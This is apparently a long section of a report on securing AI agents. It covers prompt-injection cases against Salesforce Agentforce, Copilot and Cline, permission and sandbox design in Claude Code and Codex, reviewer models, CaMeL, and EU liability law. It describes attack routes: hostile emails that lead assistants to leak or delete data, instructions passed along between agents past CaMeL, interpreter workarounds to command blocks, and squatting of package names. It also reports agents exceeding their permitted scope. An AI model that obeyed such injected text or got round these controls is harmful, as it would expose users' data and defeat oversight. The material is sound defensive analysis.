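Salesforce fixed SalesBleed in August 2026 by closing the bypass of its address control, according to *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026). Like an earlier fix, this one addressed how data left the system. In December, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) also reported three new ways for an email to make Microsoft's Copilot leak data without the user clicking anything.

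Limiting what the agent may read reduces what an attacker can steal, even if the company can't refuse the submitted text or be sure it has found every way for data to leave. In Noma's test, the employee asked about one lead, but the agent could look up the others too. If it had been able to open only that lead's record, the attacker would have received only the details they had typed in themselves.

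## Denying by default: permissions and sandboxes for AI agents

Limiting which records an agent can open is one way of applying default-deny to it. A company that can't refuse a stranger's text can still refuse most of what an agent might do after reading it:

| What the company limits | Example of a refusal |
|---|---|
| Tools | An agent that sorts bug reports has no tool for running commands |
| Arguments | A refund tool rejects any amount above £100 |
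| Files and network addresses | The agent can change files in one folder and connect only to listed sites |
| Extensions | The agent can't load a tool server or plugin that the company has not approved |
| Data flows | An address taken from a stranger's email can't become the recipient of a confidential file |

These refusals have to happen outside the model. A cleverly worded message from a customer may override a £100 limit that exists only in the system prompt, but the limit still holds if the program that pays refunds checks the amount. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* describes guidance from specialists at Amazon's cloud business and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. They write that "the model is never the control" and consider default-deny at the tool call the most important pattern for securing agents. They also want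 search results filtered before they reach the model, so that it receives only records the user could open without the agent.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *SOK* that cryptographic evidence of a tool's origin should limit which tools an agent runs, because a description that merely sounds right for the task is easy to fake.

### What coding agents refuse

Coding agents are hard to restrict because they need to run commands and change files. In October 2025 Claude Code could read files freely but asked the user before changing them or running most commands. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) introduced a sandbox in which Claude Code can run commands without asking. The operating system stops these commands from changing files outside the working folder, and a separate program passes their internet traffic only to approved domains.

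Anthropic explains that a sandbox needs to limit both network access and file changes. An agent with open network access could send the user's login keys elsewhere, and an agent that could change any file could alter the system to escape the sandbox. The limits also cover every program that a command starts, so the agent can't get around them by putting a forbidden action inside a script.

OpenAI's Codex starts with network access off. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, it can normally write only to the current workspace, and even there the folders that hold Git's records and Codex's own settings are read-only. That should prevent a hijacked agent from loosening its own rules. Users can also block Codex from reading particular files, such as those containing passwords, and write rules that allow or forbid commands based on how they begin.

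The cloud version of Codex works in two phases. The setup phase installs the packages the project needs, with access to the network and any secrets the user has configured. Codex then removes the secrets and starts the agent, which is offline by default. A prompt injection in this second phase therefore can't steal the configured secrets. A poisoned package like LiteLLM could still run during setup, while the secrets are present, so the packages need pinning as well.

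Both products have gaps that a user could easily miss. Anthropic warns that Claude Code's sandbox applies to shell commands, while its file tools and MCP servers still run directly on the user's machine. Running the whole program in a container or virtual machine isolates those too. In Codex, turning on network access for commands makes it unrestricted unless the user also turns on the feature that enforces a list of domains.

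Even when a list of permitted destinations is enforced, an agent can still leak data to those destinations, as in ForcedLeak. If a company allows access to its code-hosting site, for instance, a hijacked agent might upload private code to the attacker's account there. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that failures along permitted network paths led Anthropic to revise its designs.

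In Claude Code's web version, a program outside the sandbox holds the real Git credentials. It inspects each request, confirms that the agent is pushing only to the configured branch, and then adds the credentials. The agent can do its job without holding credentials that would work elsewhere.

AI agents under test in 2026 reached systems outside their permitted scope, so a company should try some forbidden actions before relying on the limits it sets for its agents. Codex has a command that runs any program inside the sandbox to show what it blocks.

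### Who may add tools

Claude Code users can connect any MCP server by default, and Anthropic does not audit the security of those servers. An administrator can install a file that fixes the set of servers for everyone, or write an allowlist that filters the servers users add.

Claude Code merges allowlists from different levels of settings, so users can add their own entries unless the administrator also turns on a lock. An entry that identifies a server only by name offers no security, because users choose the names and can call any server "github". To enforce the list, an administrator has to specify each server's web address or the exact command that starts it.

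Anthropic says administrators can also restrict the marketplaces from which users install plugins. Its *Deploy managed settings* explains that users can't override settings the organisation deploys, except in a few cases where a stricter setting still applies.

Codex supports default-deny for permission profiles. Administrators can list the profiles that users may choose, and OpenAI's *Permissions* specifies that Codex then blocks all others, including any that OpenAI adds in future versions.

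An approved server can still change, so the administrator also needs pinned packages for local servers and hashes of tool descriptions for hosted ones.

### What approval prompts achieve

Most products let the user approve exceptions to the rules. Anthropic reported that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal use, but it did not publish a matching figure for accidents or attacks.

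Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a newer figure of 97%. Most prompts concern routine commands that deserve approval, so high approval rates do not establish that people are careless. The same users reject 39% of Claude's plans, though they may reject many of them because the work is poor, not because it is dangerous.

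In an experiment, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding tasks and, partway through, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused early in a session, but about 5% did after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer with a real database. Even if real developers refused several times as often, they would still approve many dangerous commands.

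Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, has a second model review risky actions. It blocked 89% of the commands shown to the testers. The second model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the web pages and files the agent has read, so text on a hostile page can't reach it directly. Its review also excludes the agent's explanations, which might be persuasive and wrong.

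In Anthropic's earlier evaluation, the reviewer missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic advises people to keep reviewing changes to important infrastructure themselves.

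An outside firm, Trajectory Labs, also found that none of its prompt injections succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode, so the test could show at most a small benefit from the reviewer.

In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) objects to using more AI as the defence, because an attacker can keep trying until they find the 1% of attacks that a detector misses. The objection is strong where a fixed rule could do the same job. But no fixed rule can tell whether "clean up my branches" includes deleting the ones a colleague is using, and a second model is better than a tired person at answering such questions. The second model should run inside a sandbox to limit the effects of its mistakes. People can then review the actions that are both rare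 and serious.

### CaMeL: a plan, labels and a check

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, tracks where an action's data came from instead of judging whether the action looks suspicious. It builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to use two models, in which a planning model decides which tools to use without ever reading untrusted text, and a second model reads that text but has no tools.

Willison illustrates CaMeL with a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting:

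1. The planning model reads the request and writes a short program with three steps: fetch the latest email, have the reading model extract Bob's address, and send the reminder to that address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain that it labels each value with its source and with who may read it.
3. The reading model finds an address in the email. The interpreter labels the address as derived from that email.
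4. Before the reminder goes out, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that examines the tool, its arguments and their labels, and returns "allow" or "deny". Here the policy allows only recipients the user already trusts. For any other address, the system can ask the user.

Suppose the email also contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The planning model never receives the instruction, and the program has no step for forwarding anything. The attacker can still try to make the reading model return the stranger's address as Bob's. Willison's original design would have sent the reminder to that address, a flaw the DeepMind researchers pointed out. CaMeL's policy can block the reminder because the address is labeled as coming from the email.

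These labels work like build provenance for single values. They record where an address came from but not whether it is right. If Bob has really changed his address, the new one carries the same label as a forged one. The policy must block both or ask the user, and asking brings back the problem of people who approve everything.

The planning model also relies on descriptions of its tools. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, count these descriptions among the trusted information that shapes the plan. An operator who poisons a description could therefore influence the plan directly. CaMeL protects an agent from the emails and web pages it reads, but the company still has to approve the agent's tools and check whether their descriptions have changed.

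### How well CaMeL works, and what it costs

Peters-Gill and colleagues compared agents with and without CaMeL on an adapted version of AgentDojo. In this benchmark, agents do everyday tasks such as handling email and booking travel, while hostile text in the tools' results tries to divert them. The adapted version divides each task among several agents, with one agent giving instructions to the others. Each figure is the share of 949 attacks that succeeded:

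| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | CaMeL extended across agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0% |

The researchers had switched off CaMeL's policies, so nearly all the improvement came from keeping untrusted text away from the planning model. The newest models resisted almost every attack even without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that attacks adapted to a particular model succeed more often than the fixed attacks in a benchmark.

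The attacks that still succeeded against CaMeL all exploited the handover between agents. In one demonstration, a user asks the system to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. One agent reads the applicant database, which contains a planted instruction to email the data to an outsider. The coordinating agent, whose own plan is unaffected, pastes the summary into its request to a third agent. That agent treats the whole request as coming from its user, so its planning model reads the planted instruction and adds a step that sends the email.

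Each agent ran CaMeL correctly, but the labels disappeared when text passed from one agent to the next. The extended version sends instructions and data separately and keeps the labels attached. It also prevents the coordinating agent from putting any tool's output into an instruction.

CaMeL makes agents less capable. On a second benchmark of multi-step professional tasks, it reduced agents' completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. One reason is that the planning model has to write code to handle a tool's output before seeing any of it. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a description of every tool's output format to get reasonable results.

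Other assessments of how much CaMeL reduces an agent's performance vary widely. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its performance on AgentDojo as comparable to that of an undefended agent. In *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while the researchers' own system completed 59. The researchers had adapted CaMeL's code for the test, so a well-tuned version might complete more. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that, for the median task on GPT-4o, CaMeL used 2.82 times as much input text and 2.73 times as much output as an agent with no defence.

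Some tasks don't suit a fixed plan. If a user asks an assistant to do whatever a colleague's email requests, the necessary steps are in the untrusted text, which the planning model isn't allowed to read.

Agents that work from a screen have a similar problem, because what they should click depends on what appears. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write a long program in advance, with branches for many possible screens. Their agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models.

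An attacker can't add a branch to such a program but can influence which one the agent takes. For example, if the program includes a step for closing cookie notices, an advertisement can imitate a notice and lead the agent to a malicious site. A policy is little help here because, unlike a call to "send email", a click at a certain point on the screen has no clear meaning that a rule can check.

Nikolaou and colleagues address a different limit of CaMeL, which checks each action only when the agent is about to take it. Suppose a company requires approval before anyone disconnects a computer from its network. An agent might spend an hour investigating an alert before CaMeL detects that the plan lacks a request for approval. Their system, CaMeLoT, checks the possible paths through the plan before the agent starts. If a path breaks the rule, CaMeLoT reports it to the planning model so that the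 model can repair the plan. Because the check simplifies loops, it may reject some safe plans.

### A policy for an agent that labels issues

An agent with a narrow job can have much simpler rules. Suppose an open-source project wants an agent to give each new issue one of five labels: bug, feature request, documentation, installation or question. Cline's agent had a similar job and a tool that could run any command. A stricter policy could have nine rules:

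1. **Tools.** The agent receives the text of one issue and returns one label. It can't run commands, edit files or post comments.
2. **Arguments.** A small program accepts the answer only if it exactly matches one of the five labels. The program gets the issue number from GitHub, so the model can't relabel a different issue.
3. **Files.** The job starts with an empty folder and a read-only copy of the labelling guide. It shares no cache with any other job.
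4. **Network.** The agent's job can connect only to the model provider. The program that applies labels runs separately and can connect only to GitHub.
5. **Credentials.** Only the labelling program holds a GitHub token, with the narrowest permission available. That permission may cover more than labels, so the token stays out of the agent's job.
6. **Extensions.** The list of permitted MCP servers, skills and plugins is empty, and the agent can't change it.
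7. **Data flow.** The issue's text can affect only the choice of label. No later step may put the model's words into a command or into another agent's instructions.
8. **Failures and volume.** If the answer is not on the list, or more than 50 issues arrive in an hour, the program applies no label and leaves the issue for a person.
9. **Owner.** A named maintainer approves every change to these rules and tests them afterwards.

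The maintainer should test the second rule by sending forbidden answers, such as a sixth label, directly to the labelling program. A hostile test issue is a weaker check because the model may not follow the issue's instructions, and then the test doesn't show whether the program would have rejected a bad answer.

Suppose a stranger writes a title that tells the agent to install a package. The agent has no tool for installing packages. Even if the model follows the instruction and answers with an installation command, the program rejects the answer because it isn't one of the five labels. The rules don't depend on the model detecting the attack.

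The attacker can still choose the label on their own issue, but they could already do that by describing a feature request as a crash. They can't affect anyone else's label, because each run receives only one issue. The model may also mislabel honest reports, so a serious bug could be labeled as a question and wait until a maintainer reads it. An attacker could also use up the limit by opening 50 fake issues at the start of every hour, leaving people to sort the genuine ones.

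A label can do more damage if it triggers another process. Suppose the project later adds a second agent that can run commands and tries to fix every issue labelled "bug". The first agent can then send the attacker's text to this much more powerful agent just by applying a permitted label. The owner therefore has to review what each label triggers, as well as who can apply it.

Adding a tool can also change the risk considerably. If the maintainers let the agent answer questions, it will publish text under the project's name, and an attacker might get it to recommend a malicious package. A program can't check a free-text answer against a list of five. The maintainers could have the agent choose from prepared replies, or have a person read each answer before it is posted.

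### When one permission covers everything

Most people want agents for less predictable work than labelling, and such agents usually need a general command line. A rule that allows one command can then allow almost anything. If a developer forbids "curl", a program that sends data over the internet, but allows Python, the agent can send the same data with a few lines of Python. It can also use Python to delete files and start other programs, including curl.

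Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had created a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. It says 5% allowed every command and another 43% allowed interpreters such as Python, which it considers essentially the same in practice. Auto mode ignores these broad rules so that the commands still go to its reviewer. Rules about command names reduce prompts, but limits on files and network access have to come from the operating system, which applies them whichever program is running.

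Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but laborious to maintain, because somebody has to configure each new capability and a task that needs the wider network or the host machine breaks the isolation. If the rules block too much, people switch them off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, which leaves those users less protected than if they had kept looser rules on.

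Dividing the work between agents can preserve more of their usefulness. Amazon and SANS specialists warn against combining sensitive data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world in one agent. A company could have one agent read customers' emails and fill in a form with fixed fields, and another use the form to look up accounts without seeing the emails. But if the form has an "other comments" box that the second agent reads as part of its instructions, the customer's text still reaches that agent.

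## European law: who answers for a component

When an agent with too much access leaks customer data, somebody has to repair the fault, somebody may have failed to pass on a warning, and somebody may owe the customers money. People call all of this accountability, but the word has three separate meanings:

- **Ownership:** a named person inside a company answers for a component.
- **A duty to inform:** a supplier must give certain facts about a component to the next company in the chain or to an authority.
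- **Liability:** a company must pay for the harm a component caused.

A volunteer who maintains a free package may clearly own it without having any legal duty to inform or compensate its users. The EU's AI Act, Cyber Resilience Act and Product Liability Directive deal with information duties and liability, but none of them requires a company to name an owner for each component it uses. Companies have to arrange that themselves.

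### What the AI Act makes suppliers disclose

Under the AI Act, a provider is a company that develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer is a company that uses a system. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows these definitions alongside the changes that EU lawmakers made in July 2026.

The duty to inform starts with providers of general-purpose models, such as the language models behind most assistants. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires them to keep each model's documentation up to date and make it available to companies that intend to build the model into their systems. *Annex XII* lists the minimum contents, which include the model's intended tasks, release date, licence, architecture, size and input limits, and the type and provenance of its training data.

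This helps a company choose a model and fill in an inventory, but it helps much less with a security problem, because the list does not include known vulnerabilities, a security contact, a hash, or notice before the model changes. The documentation must also give customers a good understanding of the model's "capabilities and limitations". A customer could argue that this requirement covers the results of prompt-injection tests, but neither text mentions them.

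Providers of open models don't have to supply this documentation unless the model is in the Act's "systemic risk" category, meant for the most capable models. They still have to publish a summary of the training content. The furniture retailer that fine-tuned an open-weight model might therefore learn something about the model's training data but receive no documentation. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, fine-tuning makes a company responsible for a model only in exceptional cases, so the retailer would probably not be responsible for it.

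The duties are heavier for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its name on one, substantially modifies one, or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. If a shop bought a support assistant and adapted it to rank job applicants, it would take on all the provider's duties for a hiring system. The original supplier would have to give the shop technical documentation, a list of known failure modes and access for testing. The supplier can avoid this obligation by stating clearly that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one, and many suppliers will presumably add that to their terms.

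Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies models, tools, services or components for it. The agreement must specify the information and technical help the provider needs to comply with the Act. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, cautions that real supply chains are often far more complex than the roles the Act defines. Before the July changes became law, MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties in AI Act changes* reported a provisional deal to extend these duties to providers of general-purpose models and to penalise breaches.

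The exemption from the written agreement for free open-source tools does not cover general-purpose models. The publisher of an open model may therefore be exempt from the Annex XII duty but still need an agreement with every company that uses the model in a high-risk system. This seems hard to arrange when anyone can download the model and the publisher may not know who uses it.

The changes took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. They also postponed the high-risk rules, including Article 25. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. Article 53 has applied to new models since August 2025. An ordinary support assistant is not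 a high-risk system, so Article 25 would not cover it even after these dates.

### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires of manufacturers

The Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 applies to software and hardware that companies supply in the EU if it can connect to a device or network. Most of the Act's duties fall on the manufacturer, meaning the company that markets the product under its own name, even free of charge.

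The Act covers a hosted service only as part of a product, and only if the manufacturer designed the service or had it designed and the product would lose a function without it. A support assistant inside a shop's phone app would probably qualify, but one that exists only on a web page may not.

From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must exercise "due diligence" when they add third-party components to their products, including free ones. The Act's recitals suggest checking whether a component receives regular security updates and whether public databases list vulnerabilities in it. LiteLLM would probably have passed both checks on the morning of the attack. A manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component must also repair its own product, tell the component's maintainer, and share any fix it has written.

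Manufacturers must also compile an SBOM, which only has to cover top-level dependencies. Authorities can request it, but customers have no general right to see it. CISA's 2026 list also covers dependencies below that level, which would matter in a case like LiteLLM's, because many products contained the package only indirectly.

The reporting rules came first and have applied since 11 September 2026, including to products already on the market. A manufacturer has to report two kinds of event to a national incident-response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency:

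| Event | What counts | Early warning | Fuller notice | Final report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actively exploited vulnerability | Reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used the flaw | Within 24 hours | Within 72 hours | Within 14 days of a fix or mitigation |
| Severe incident | For example, malicious code in the product, or harm to its ability to protect sensitive data | Within 24 hours | Within 72 hours | Within a month of the fuller notice |

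The manufacturer must also inform affected users. The poisoned LiteLLM releases would have met the definition of a severe incident because they ran malicious code on users' systems. ForcedLeak would not have counted as an exploited vulnerability, because only researchers had used it.

Manufacturers will also need a contact point that doesn't rely only on automated tools, and procedures for handling vulnerability reports. The procedures matter more. Cline had a contact address, but a researcher's warnings still went unanswered for weeks.

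The Act has lighter rules for open-source software stewards, organisations that give lasting support to free software meant for commercial use. The Apache Software Foundation, which looks after Log4j, appears to be one. A steward must have a security policy, cooperate with authorities, and report exploited vulnerabilities to the extent that it takes part in development. Authorities can't fine a steward for breaking these rules. An individual volunteer is not a steward, because the definition covers only legal persons such as foundations and companies.

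### What the Product Liability Directive compensates

Someone who has suffered harm must claim compensation under a different law. The European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products even if they were not careless. It explicitly covers software as a product, whether the software runs on the customer's device or in the cloud. The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's summary of the law, *Liability for defective products*.

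Under the Directive, if a manufacturer builds a defective component into a product, the injured person can claim from the manufacturer, the component's maker, or both. Each can be liable for the full amount, and whichever pays can try to recover money from the other. A contract can't remove the injured person's claim, but a small software supplier can agree with its business customer that the customer won't seek to recover compensation from the supplier.

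Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. They must also presume a defect if technical complexity makes the defect excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. The recitals give the inner workings of an AI system as an example of such complexity. The company can try to rebut either presumption. Good records of components and versions could therefore help a manufacturer defend itself.

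The Directive covers only certain kinds of damage. Individuals can claim for death, personal injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. They can't claim for property they use only for professional purposes, or for data they use for any professional purpose. A company can't claim for its own losses. A privacy breach or data leak doesn't by itself give anyone a claim under the Directive.

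### One leak with two causes

Suppose a German company sells a support assistant that shops install on their own servers. A Dutch furniture shop uses it to answer customers' emails. The assistant includes a skill for order enquiries that the German company bought from a freelance developer. It is March 2028, and the product is new enough for all three laws to apply.

In one version of the story, an error in the skill makes the assistant look up orders by surname alone, so it sends 3,000 customers' addresses and purchases to the wrong people. In the other, the skill works properly, but the assistant follows an instruction in a stranger's email and sends the same records to an outside address.

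| Party | After the faulty skill | After the hostile email |
|---|---|---|
| The shop | Reports a data breach; may owe its customers compensation | The same |
| The German company | Probably reports a severe incident; tells the freelancer about the flaw | Probably reports a severe incident and an exploited vulnerability |
| The freelancer | May have to report too; may owe the German company money under their contract | Nothing |
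| The model's provider | Nothing | Probably nothing, although its model followed the instruction |
| The sender of the email | Not involved | Liable, if anyone can find them |

The shop's duties come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. The shop must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours unless the leak is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell the customers. White & Case reports that changes to the GDPR are still under negotiation, so these rules may change by 2028.

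Customers could also claim compensation from the shop under the GDPR, for distress as well as financial loss. In *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023), a case about a hacked tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that a successful attack does not by itself prove that security was inadequate. But the organisation has to prove its measures were appropriate. After the hostile email, the shop would have to explain why an assistant that answers one customer at a time could read 3,000 records and send them to a stranger. If the German company had designed the assistant that way, the shop could try to recover its losses under their contract.

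The AI Act would add very little in either version. Its duty to report serious incidents applies to high-risk systems and the most capable models, and the assistant is not a high-risk system.

Liability for the faulty skill depends on who installed it. The German company chose this one, so it is liable for the skill as part of its product. If a shop employee had downloaded the skill from a public marketplace, the company could reply that it had only made such additions technically possible. Under the Product Liability Directive's recitals, that alone doesn't amount to consent to them. The shop would then have no manufacturer to hold liable for the skill, except perhaps the freelancer.

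The freelancer's position depends on whether the skill counts as software. The Cyber Resilience Act defines software as "computer code", while a skill may consist of ordinary sentences. The Product Liability Directive does not treat information as a product. A court could reasonably decide that instructions that control a program are more like code than an e-book, but neither law settles the question. The answer matters less for the German company, which is responsible for its whole product either way.

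### Whether prompt injection is a defect

Suppose the hostile email also makes the assistant delete the room plans that customers drew for their homes and saved in their accounts. If the shop has no backup, the customers have lost private data, a loss that the Product Liability Directive covers. They would still have to show that the assistant was defective, meaning it lacked the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

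The German company could argue that every language model is susceptible to prompt injection, so nobody is entitled to expect an immune one. This argument has some force, because nobody can yet guarantee prevention. The company's other likely defences look weaker. If the product was defective, the company can't reduce its liability by blaming the attacker, and the European Parliament and Council specifically mention third parties who exploit a cybersecurity vulnerability. A warning in the manual doesn't make a defective product safe. The defence for defects that science could not yet discover is also unlikely to work, because prompt injection has had a name since 2022 and the defence doesn't cover known defects that nobody can yet fix.

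The customers' best argument would be that the company could have built safeguards into the software around the model, by requiring confirmation before the assistant deleted anything or limiting it to the sender's account. People can reasonably expect a shop's AI assistant not to delete thousands of customers' files because of one email. A court could therefore find the product defective without deciding whether the model's susceptibility is itself a defect. No court has ruled on this under the new Directive, which does not apply until December 2026.

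The Cyber Resilience Act requires products to be free of known exploitable vulnerabilities when they go on sale. It defines a vulnerability as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit, which seems to include prompt injection. The Act calls a vulnerability exploitable only if an adversary could use it effectively under practical conditions, so a manufacturer can argue that its assistant meets the requirement if it can't do anything harmful after reading a hostile email. This reading is more workable than a literal one, which could keep almost any assistant that reads strangers' emails off the market. It would also reward companies that limit their agents' permissions, but regulators have yet to confirm it.

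### Parts that nobody answers for

All three laws exempt some free open-source work. The AI Act mostly exempts open-source systems that are not high-risk. The other two laws don't apply to developers who share free software outside a commercial activity. A manufacturer that builds such software into a commercial product becomes responsible for that product. This division of risk is fair because the manufacturer earns the money and chooses the parts. But it protects nobody when a shop installs a free skill itself, since no manufacturer has taken responsibility for that choice.

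If a manufacturer is based outside the EU, the Product Liability Directive lets an injured person claim from the importer or from the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. If neither exists, the person can claim from a company that stores and ships the product. A distributor becomes liable if it fails to identify one of these businesses, or its own supplier, within a month of a request. These rules work well for physical goods, but a file downloaded from a foreign website may have no importer and no company that stores and ships it.

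An anonymous publisher is harder still to pursue, because nobody can sign an agreement with an unidentified account on a skill marketplace or take it to court. The marketplace can be liable under the Directive, but only if it sells to consumers, leads them to believe that it or someone under its control supplies the product, and then fails to identify a responsible business. A free registry for developers will rarely meet those conditions. EU countries can choose whether to set up funds for victims who have nobody to claim from.

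A company can use these laws to screen components before anything goes wrong. The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to give their name and contact details with each product. A company that refuses components without this information would exclude most anonymous publishers, but also some good free software.

### The US course and a European standard

The United States relied on the government's power as a customer. In memorandum M-22-18, issued in 2022, the White House budget office told federal agencies to use software only from producers that attested to following secure development practices. CISA published a common form for these statements in 2024. The budget office withdrew the government-wide requirement in January 2026 through memorandum M-26-05. Each agency now decides what assurance it needs, and may still use the form or ask for an SBOM in its contracts.

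The US policy was narrower than the EU's laws because it covered only sales to the federal government. It also relied on producers to describe their own processes. A supplier with an intruder in its build system, as SolarWinds had, could have signed such a statement honestly. Still, a single form was less work for suppliers than a different questionnaire from every agency, and they may now lose that advantage.

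EN 304 223 is a voluntary standard for the security of AI models and systems, published by the European standards organisation ETSI. It assigns responsibilities according to the work each party does. Developers create or adapt a model or system, system operators deploy it, and data custodians control access to the data and protect its integrity. In the example, the German company is the developer and the shop is the system operator. The shop is probably also the data custodian, because it controls the customer records.

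These roles are closer to ownership than the legal categories are. After the hostile email, the developer would examine why the assistant could send records in bulk, and the data custodian would examine why it could read all of them. But a role can belong to a whole company, and one company can hold several roles, so the shop still has to decide which employee has the authority to switch the assistant off.

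### Cost, paperwork and early reporting

Critics object that rules like these cost too much, particularly for small companies, because checking components takes time and even a modest product may contain hundreds. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, small companies face no fines for missing the 24-hour deadline, and the Commission can create a simpler form for their technical documents. Springlex's *Article 25 Security attestation of free and open-source software* (2024) reproduces a provision of the same Act that allows voluntary programmes for assessing free software, so one careful assessment could serve many manufacturers. Somebody would have to pay for that assessment, though, because volunteers who already lack time are unlikely to do it for free.

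Another objection is that companies will produce documents without becoming more secure. M-26-05 made much the same criticism of the earlier US policy. The objection also applies to Annex XII, since a provider could fill in every item and leave its customers no better prepared for an attack. It is less convincing against the reporting rules, which apply to events that have happened, and against the Product Liability Directive, under which certificates won't defeat a claim if the product was defective. The effect of "due diligence" depends on what evidence regulators accept. Companies will fill in checklists if that is enough, but they will need a working approval process if regulators ask to see a component they refused and the reason for the refusal.

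Early reporting also carries a risk, because a manufacturer may have to describe a flaw to the authorities before it has a fix, and a central collection of unrepaired flaws is an attractive target for attackers. The Act allows the authorities to delay passing on a report in exceptional circumstances, and requires strict limits on who sees flaws that have no fix. Prompt injection will test these limits, because a report may describe an attack that the manufacturer can mitigate but not fully prevent, and that also works on other companies' products.

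## Prompt injection and supply-chain attacks compared

Some researchers classify both poisoned packages and prompt injection as supply-chain attacks. A company that installed a poisoned package can tell its customers which version to remove, but there is no such version when its AI assistant followed instructions in a stranger's email. The classification matters because it influences which defences a company buys.

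The four questions get mostly positive answers for parts that a company installs or connects, and mostly negative ones for text that strangers send:

| Part | Can it be listed? | Can it be verified? | Can it be refused by default? | Does someone answer for it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code package (LiteLLM) | Yes, if the list covers build tools and laptops | Yes, and people can read the code | Yes, at little cost | The maintainers, and someone at each company who replaces stolen credentials |
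| Downloaded model weights | The files, yes; their ancestry, rarely | The files, yes; learned behaviour, no | Yes, by format, publisher or hash | The publisher, who may have to retrain the model to repair it |
| Agent skill (ClawHub) | Yes, except for pages it links to | The text, yes; its effect, only by testing | Yes | An employee, if the company approves skills; otherwise often an unknown account |
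| Hosted tool | Its address and description | Only the description | Yes, with a private registry | The operator, often without any agreement |
| Hosted model | Its name and version | Only through tests | Yes | The provider, as far as the contract goes |
| Issue title (Cline) | Only after it arrives | No, because no approved original exists | Only by giving up most of the agent's usefulness | Nobody for the text; Cline for the agent |
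| Sales form entry (ForcedLeak) | Only after it arrives | No, for the same reason | No, because the form exists for strangers | Nobody for the text; the company and Salesforce for the system that reads it |

The G7 list, permission systems and European laws have no rows because they are ways of improving these answers.

### Dependencies that an agent chooses at run time

An agent gathers much of its guidance as it works. *SOK*, by Yang and colleagues, contrasts this with a conventional program, whose developer names each library and whose installer selects an exact file before the program runs. An agent searches for documents and tools that seem relevant, and whatever it finds can change what it does next. The paper therefore counts this material as a dependency and calls an attacker who plants text where agents will find it a "runtime supplier".

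One example is an agent that books business travel. It searches the web for hotels near a conference in Berlin and finds a blog post claiming that one hotel offers a corporate discount through an online service. The agent then downloads and runs a Python library that the post recommends. Nobody at the company had seen the post or the library when they deployed the agent, and either could be malicious.

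The library is an ordinary package, except that it is installed at an unusual time. An allowlist can block it, and the agent can still book a room at full price. The blog post is harder to block because searching the web is part of the agent's job. The company could limit the agent to a few travel sites, but the agent would then miss many hotels.

The comparison with a supply chain works well when an agent is choosing a tool. Coding agents sometimes refer to packages that do not exist. Yang and colleagues cite research showing that the same invented names recur across models and prompts, so an attacker can register a likely name and wait for an agent to request it. An attacker can also write a tool's description to match common requests, so that agents prefer it to the genuine tool. Badhe and Tiwari describe a similar attack on skills, in which a publisher uploads many near-copies of a malicious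 skill so that a search is more likely to return one. An allowlist of exact packages, tools and skills would stop these attacks.

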